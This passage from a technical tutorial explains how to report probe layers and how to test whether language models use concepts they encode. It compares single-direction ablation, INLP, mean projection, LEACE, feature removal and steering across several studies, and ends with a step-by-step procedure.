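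The rule for selecting a layer matters as much as the score. From the smallest to the largest Pythia model, Henry's average handoff depth falls from 0.627 to 0.412 of the model's depth if he counts each concept's shallowest segment, but rises from 0.725 to 0.874 if he counts the highest-scoring one. Researchers therefore need to state which layers they considered, which data they used to choose among them, and how they handled curves with several peaks.

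To compare models with different numbers of blocks, we also need relative depth. In four models that Vicidomini compared, the truth peak fell at relative depths between 0.32 and 0.54, so the same fraction would not locate it in all of them. Definitions of relative depth also differ. If blocks are numbered from zero, block 15 of 28 is at 15/28, or 0.54, under Henry's definition, and at 15/27, or 0.56, under the one that Odonnat and colleagues use. Reporting the block number, the total number of blocks and the numbering convention avoids the ambiguity.

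A report must also give the submodule and the token position along with the layer number. Odonnat and colleagues, for example, average each submodule's output over all the text tokens, while Vicidomini and Henry read a single token. A full description of Vicidomini's result on the curated pairs would be that the highest held-out AUC among 29 layers was 0.938, in the residual stream after block 15 of 28 (counting from zero), at the final full stop, with p = 0.005 from a permutation test that repeated the search.

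## Checking whether the model uses the concept where the probe reads it

A high score from a probe refitted at layer 20 shows that the concept is readable there, but the model may have finished using it by then or may read it along a different direction.

A made-up state with three coordinates shows how a probe and an intervention can both miss the coordinate that the model uses for truth. Let y be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let the state at some layer be (y, y, 0). Later blocks read only the second coordinate and write the model's answer into the third, which is the only one that the output step reads. A probe on the first coordinate classifies perfectly, but the model never reads that coordinate. Adding a large number to the third coordinate changes the answer, even though it carries no information about truth at this layer.

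Researchers can test whether a model uses a concept by removing the concept and measuring what the model can still do. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with grammatical properties in BERT, an early language model trained to fill in missing words. They found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much the model's word predictions depended on it.

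### Removing one direction

The most common version of this test removes only the probe's own axis. If w is the axis, scaled to length 1, the model continues its computation from

h′ = h − (h · w)w

instead of h. This is single-direction ablation. Researchers often take a large fall in task accuracy as evidence that the model needs the concept, and a negligible fall as evidence that it doesn't.

Removing the first coordinate from (y, y, 0) leaves (0, y, 0). The old probe fails, but a new one can read the second coordinate perfectly, and the model's answers don't change because its later blocks read that coordinate. If they had read the first, the model would have failed. The concept is still in the state in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model could answer without it. The example extends one from *Refit the Probe*, a preprint by Yuhang Jiang, which found the same problem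 in trained models.

Jiang used three tasks in which the model has to keep track of something as it reads:

- In Parity, the model reads zeros and ones and reports whether the number of ones so far is odd.
- In S3, it tracks the order of three objects as they are swapped and rotated, which gives six possible answers.
- In Dyck-2, it reads two kinds of brackets and reports the nesting depth, from 0 to 10.

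The main experiments covered transformers, two versions of Mamba (an architecture that carries a running state forward instead of using attention) and two older recurrent networks, the LSTM and the GRU. Each model had four layers and 128 dimensions. Four training runs for each combination of task and architecture produced 60 models.

After Jiang removed one direction, a refitted probe's accuracy stayed within 0.02 of its original value in 58 of the 60 cases. Accuracy was 1.000 before and after the removal in the bracket transformer, and it went from 0.987 to 0.988 in the Parity Mamba. Removing all the directions that a multi-class probe used didn't prevent recovery either.

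The effect on the task varied much more. Removing the probe's direction lowered the bracket transformer's task accuracy by close to a third, while the drops on Parity and S3 were between 0.0% and 4.9%. But an appendix gives drops of 19% and 32% for two of the Parity models, so these figures need checking. The problem with the test doesn't depend on these figures, because the refitted probe recovered regardless of how much task accuracy fell.

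Preprocessing can also make a single direction a poor target for intervention. If we fit a probe on standardised coordinates, then to return to the original space we divide each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation, which gives more weight to coordinates that barely vary. In a pretrained Mamba model fine-tuned on Parity, the resulting direction carried no more variance than a random one, and removing it reduced performance by 0.02%.

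### Removing directions until no linear probe works

Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, repeats the removal until there is nothing left for a linear probe to find:

1. Fit a linear probe at the chosen layer.
2. Remove its direction from every state.
3. Fit a new probe on what remains, and remove its direction too.
4. Continue until a new probe does no better than chance on held-out data, or until a fixed limit.
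5. Run the model with all the collected directions removed at that layer, and measure its task accuracy.

In the made-up state, the first round could remove the first coordinate and the second round could remove the second. No information about truth would remain, and the model would fail.

Removing 100 directions from a 128-dimensional state could damage a model whatever those directions contained, so Jiang also removed random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. The table shows the fraction of above-chance task accuracy lost in each case. A drop of 1 means the model fell to chance. Layers are numbered from 0.

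| Task and model | Layer | Directions removed | Refitted probe's accuracy (chance) | Drop after INLP | Drop after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Transformer | 3 | 96 | 0.656 (0.5) | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Parity, Mamba | 3 | 72 | 0.512 (0.5) | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| S3, Transformer | 3 | 96 | 0.194 (0.167) | 0.968 | 0.039 |
| Dyck-2, Transformer | 0 | 100 | 0.314 (0.091) | 0.932 | 0.586 |
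| Dyck-2, Mamba | 2 | 100 | 0.446 (0.091) | 0.699 | 0.307 |
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 9–11 | 140 | 0.538 (0.5) | 0.713 | 0.024 |
| Parity, Mamba-130M | 22–23 | 255 | 0.635 (0.5) | 0.886 | 0.013 |

(The last two rows are pretrained models with 768 dimensions.)

On Parity and S3, nine of the ten combinations of task and small model lost between 0.78 and 0.98, while random removal caused a loss of at most 0.039. Single-direction ablation had made the same representations look almost irrelevant. The last row is for the pretrained Mamba that lost only 0.02% when Jiang removed the probe's direction.

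This reversal is limited evidence about location. Most of the Parity and S3 tests were at the last layer, where only normalisation and the output step remain. The probe's labels are also the answers the model was trained to give. If no linear probe can recover the answer from the final state, a linear output step will almost certainly fail too, wherever the model computed the answer.

The bracket transformer provides better evidence of dependence at an early layer, because three more blocks follow the one Jiang tested. The effect of removing 100 directions there is hard to interpret, since removing 100 random directions lowered performance by 0.586. But removing only 32 directions lowered it by 0.829, compared with 0.038 for 32 random ones. Probes could still read some of the nesting depth after Jiang removed all 100 directions, so the removal severely damaged the representation but did not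 completely erase it.

The random subspaces have as many dimensions as the INLP subspaces, but may not account for the same amount of variation. Jiang matched variance for single directions, and removing those control directions lowered performance by no more than 0.004. Matching variance for whole subspaces too would make the INLP results more convincing.

INLP removes only information that a linear probe can read. If the concept is whether two stored facts match, as in the earlier example, INLP has nothing to remove, but later blocks could still compute the answer. This may have happened in one of the small Parity Mambas, where probe accuracy fell to chance after INLP removed 23 directions, yet the model performed as well as before. Normalisation might have turned a nonlinear trace into something the output step could read, although Jiang didn't test this.

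Even linear removal is difficult in larger models. Probe accuracy fell to chance within the limit of 256 removed directions in only 4 of the 16 pretrained runs. After partial removal, a small drop in the model's performance wouldn't show that the model can work without the concept.

### Removing less of everything else

A large drop is ambiguous too, because the removed directions can contain other information that the model needs. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the BERT experiments with less destructive methods. One of these, mean projection, removes a single direction per class, which runs from the average state of the other classes to the average state of that class.

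Intact BERT predicted 94.12% of words correctly. The table gives its accuracy after they removed three grammatical properties:

| Property | INLP | Random, same number as INLP | Mean projection | Random, same number as mean projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.74% | 4.67% | 79.49% | 93.98% |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 14.60% | 4.86% | 65.39% | 93.85% |
| Coarse part of speech | 72.95% | 90.21% | 86.87% | 94.05% |

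For two of the three properties, random removal did more damage than INLP, so the damage from INLP doesn't show that BERT needed those properties. INLP used 779 projections for grammatical relations. If this was the standard BERT with 768 dimensions, that many random projections would leave almost nothing of the original state.

Mean projection removed only 41 directions for the same property, and this did more damage than removing 41 random ones. It also lowered a new probe's accuracy from 76.77% to 14.33%, close to the 11.44% from always guessing the most common relation. LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about the labels, gave similar results.

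Removing so few directions can be enough because a linear classifier relies on differences between class means. Once the means coincide, no set of weights improves the fit of an ordinary logistic regression. In the made-up state, the difference of means points along (1, 1, 0), and removing that one direction turns (y, y, 0) into (0, 0, 0). Jiang removed the directions of classifier weights, which can point well away from the difference of means, and the refitted probes recovered. For a two-class concept, removing the difference of means instead can make the concept linearly unreadable in one step, at least on the data used to estimate that difference. Sampling error can leave some of the concept readable on new data, so a refit is still necessary.

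Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the model after removing them. Accuracy returned to about 97% for all three properties after mean projection. After INLP, it reached only 87% for grammatical relations and 92% for fine-grained parts of speech, which suggests that INLP had also removed other useful information.

### Where removing the probe's direction hurts most

Jiang also compared readability with single-direction ablation at every layer of three pretrained models fine-tuned on the bracket task:

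| Model | Most readable layer | Probe accuracy there | Drop there | Layer with the largest drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 98.8% | 18.6% | 7 | 30.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 98.8% | 3.8% | 9 | 21.2% |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 99.0% | 0.7% | 19 | 46.3% |

In all three, the layer where the concept is most readable comes after the layer where removing the probe's direction does the most damage. The largest drops have standard deviations of around 20 percentage points across four training runs, so their exact sizes are not reliable.

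The distance between the peaks also depends on how we define the best layer. Pythia-160M's probe is close to its maximum from layer 6 onwards. Elsewhere in the preprint, Jiang chooses the earliest layer within half a point of the maximum. For Pythia-160M, that would be layer 6 to 10, depending on the training run, a range that includes layer 7, where removal did the most damage. For Mamba-130M, the same rule gives layers 20 to 23, just after the largest drop. The separation between the peaks is therefore much smaller for these two models than the table suggests.

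Mamba's last layer is more informative because only normalisation and the output step follow it, so the answer has to pass through its state. Yet removing the probe's direction there causes a drop of only 0.7%, so a negligible drop doesn't mean that the model has stopped using the information.

Activation patching supports the same conclusion. Jiang copied the state at one position in layer 22 from a run on one bracket string into a run on another. This restored 98.4% of the difference in the score for the first string's answer. The state one block before the end was almost enough to determine the answer, even though removing one direction had little effect at the end.

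These results don't show at which layer the model depends most on nesting depth. Finding that layer would require fully removing nesting depth at every layer, which Jiang didn't do.

### Removing the features behind a probe score

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) removed the parts of the computation that feed a probe instead of the probe's direction. They approximated each FFN's output with a transcoder, a model that rebuilds the output from a small number of active features. For each prompt, they traced which features raised the probe's score and which raised the score of the model's next token. They then removed the features that raised only the probe's score, only the token's score, or both.

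The results for Gemma-2-2B come from 50 prompts per concept. Each cell gives the average probe score after removal, followed by how often the most likely next token changed.

| Concept and layer | Original score | Probe-only features removed | Next-token-only features removed | Shared features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, 22 | 102.52 | 41.28, 0% | 101.82, 100% | 36.50, 38% |
| Sentiment, 21 | 28.31 | −12.11, 0% | 28.70, 100% | 0.57, 30% |
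| Reasoning, 15 | −21.44 | −16.39, 0% | −20.91, 92% | −11.24, 17% |
| Truthfulness, 14 | 41.87 | 29.84, 25% | 41.84, 100% | 2.93, 67% |

For toxicity, the probe's score fell by 60%, but none of the predicted tokens changed. A probe score can therefore depend heavily on features that don't affect the next token.

Palit and colleagues conclude that recognising a concept and generating text rely on separate mechanisms. Their design made much of this separation likely from the start, because the probe-only group excludes every feature that the tracing had linked to the next token. If the model uses the concept to choose that token, the relevant features should be in the shared group. Removing the shared features changed the token in 17% to 67% of cases, most often for truthfulness. The next token is also a narrow measure of behavior, since a model might recognise a toxic quotation but use that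 information only several words later.

The fall in score doesn't show that the concept became unreadable either. If removal lowered the scores of toxic and harmless prompts by the same amount, the AUC wouldn't change. The study reports scores along the original axis but doesn't report a refitted probe, so the concept could also still be readable in another direction.

For the table, Palit and colleagues chose the layers where the average probe score for positive examples rose fastest, among those where the probe's accuracy was close to its peak. They used this rule because a probe can read a concept at a layer that only carries forward what earlier layers wrote. But they also removed features from earlier layers. For toxicity, the two most informative features were in the first layer, 22 layers before the probe. The experiment shows which earlier computations affect the probe's score, but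 it doesn't show that the model forms or uses the concept at layer 22.

### Steering at a late layer and a middle one

Steering means adding a direction to the residual stream to change the model's output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tests whether the logit lens can identify a good layer for this. For tasks such as completing a sequence of weekdays, Billa subtracted the mean activation on prompts with other answers from the mean activation on prompts with a chosen answer. Adding this difference to the activations on the other prompts should make the chosen answer more likely.

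In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the logit lens gave the right answer most often at layers 23 to 25. Steering at the selected layer raised the probability of the chosen answer by 0.16 to 0.39 in four of five task families. At layer 13, the middle layer, the largest increase was 0.006. For the fifth family, geography, the selected layer was the model's last, and steering there raised the probability by only 0.003; steering worked best at layer 22.

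The same contrast appeared in generated text. When Billa steered prompts about London towards Paris at layer 22, the model placed Big Ben in Paris. Steering at layer 13 didn't change its completions. In a smaller model, the 16-layer OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, steering worked at layer 13 but not at layer 8. Steering at middle layers can work, though. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which also has 16 layers, steering the model's tendency to refuse requests worked from layer 8 onwards.

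Probe accuracy was a poor guide to which layer was best for steering. Logistic probes exceeded 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering on the sequence prompts at the probe's best layer raised the probability by only 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. The high accuracy may be misleading because only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the chosen answer. If the probe's task was to identify those 10, as the description suggests, a probe that always predicted "no" would be 98% accurate.

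It is also unclear how much the logit lens improves on simply choosing a late layer. Always steering at layer 24, the second to last, matched the layer chosen with the lens for three families and came close for the other two. After Billa controlled for depth, the correlation between lens accuracy and steering across layers was still positive (0.51), but it was not significant for geography alone.

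Steering tests whether adding a vector at some layer can change the output. A vector added at a late layer passes through few blocks, so one that the output step turns into "Paris" can work even if the model doesn't use the concept of Paris at that layer. This is like adding to the third coordinate in the made-up state. If steering fails at layer 13, the model may still use the concept there, since later blocks may read it along another direction or respond only to a larger vector.

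### A procedure for testing dependence

We can combine these checks into one procedure:

1. **Detect the concept.** Fit a probe and score it on held-out examples, using a task whose answer should depend on the concept.
2. **Remove it.** Start with the difference of means or LEACE, and use INLP if the concept is still readable. Fit the probe and intervene on exactly the same vector. In some software, for example, the last stored state of a Pythia model has already been normalised, while an intervention changes it before normalisation.
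3. **Refit to confirm the removal.** Run new examples through the removal and fit a fresh linear probe. If it still beats chance, report its score and don't treat a small drop in performance as evidence that the model can do without the concept. A nonlinear probe can show whether some of the information survives in another form.
4. **Measure behavior.** Report the change in task accuracy, and also check an unrelated task to detect general damage.
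5. **Compare with random removal.** Remove random subspaces with the same number of dimensions and, if possible, about the same variance.
6. **Repeat across layers.** Use the same number of directions at each layer where possible, and plot the refitted probe's score next to the drop in performance.

The last plot needs careful interpretation because later blocks can write the concept again after an early removal, which also complicated Henry's comparison of layers. We can check for this by refitting probes at the layers after the intervention. Suppose removing the concept at layer 10 doesn't hurt task performance. If a probe can read the concept again at layer 14, the model may still depend on it from there onwards. If probes can't read it at any later layer, the model may have finished using its linear form by layer 10, or may never have needed it.
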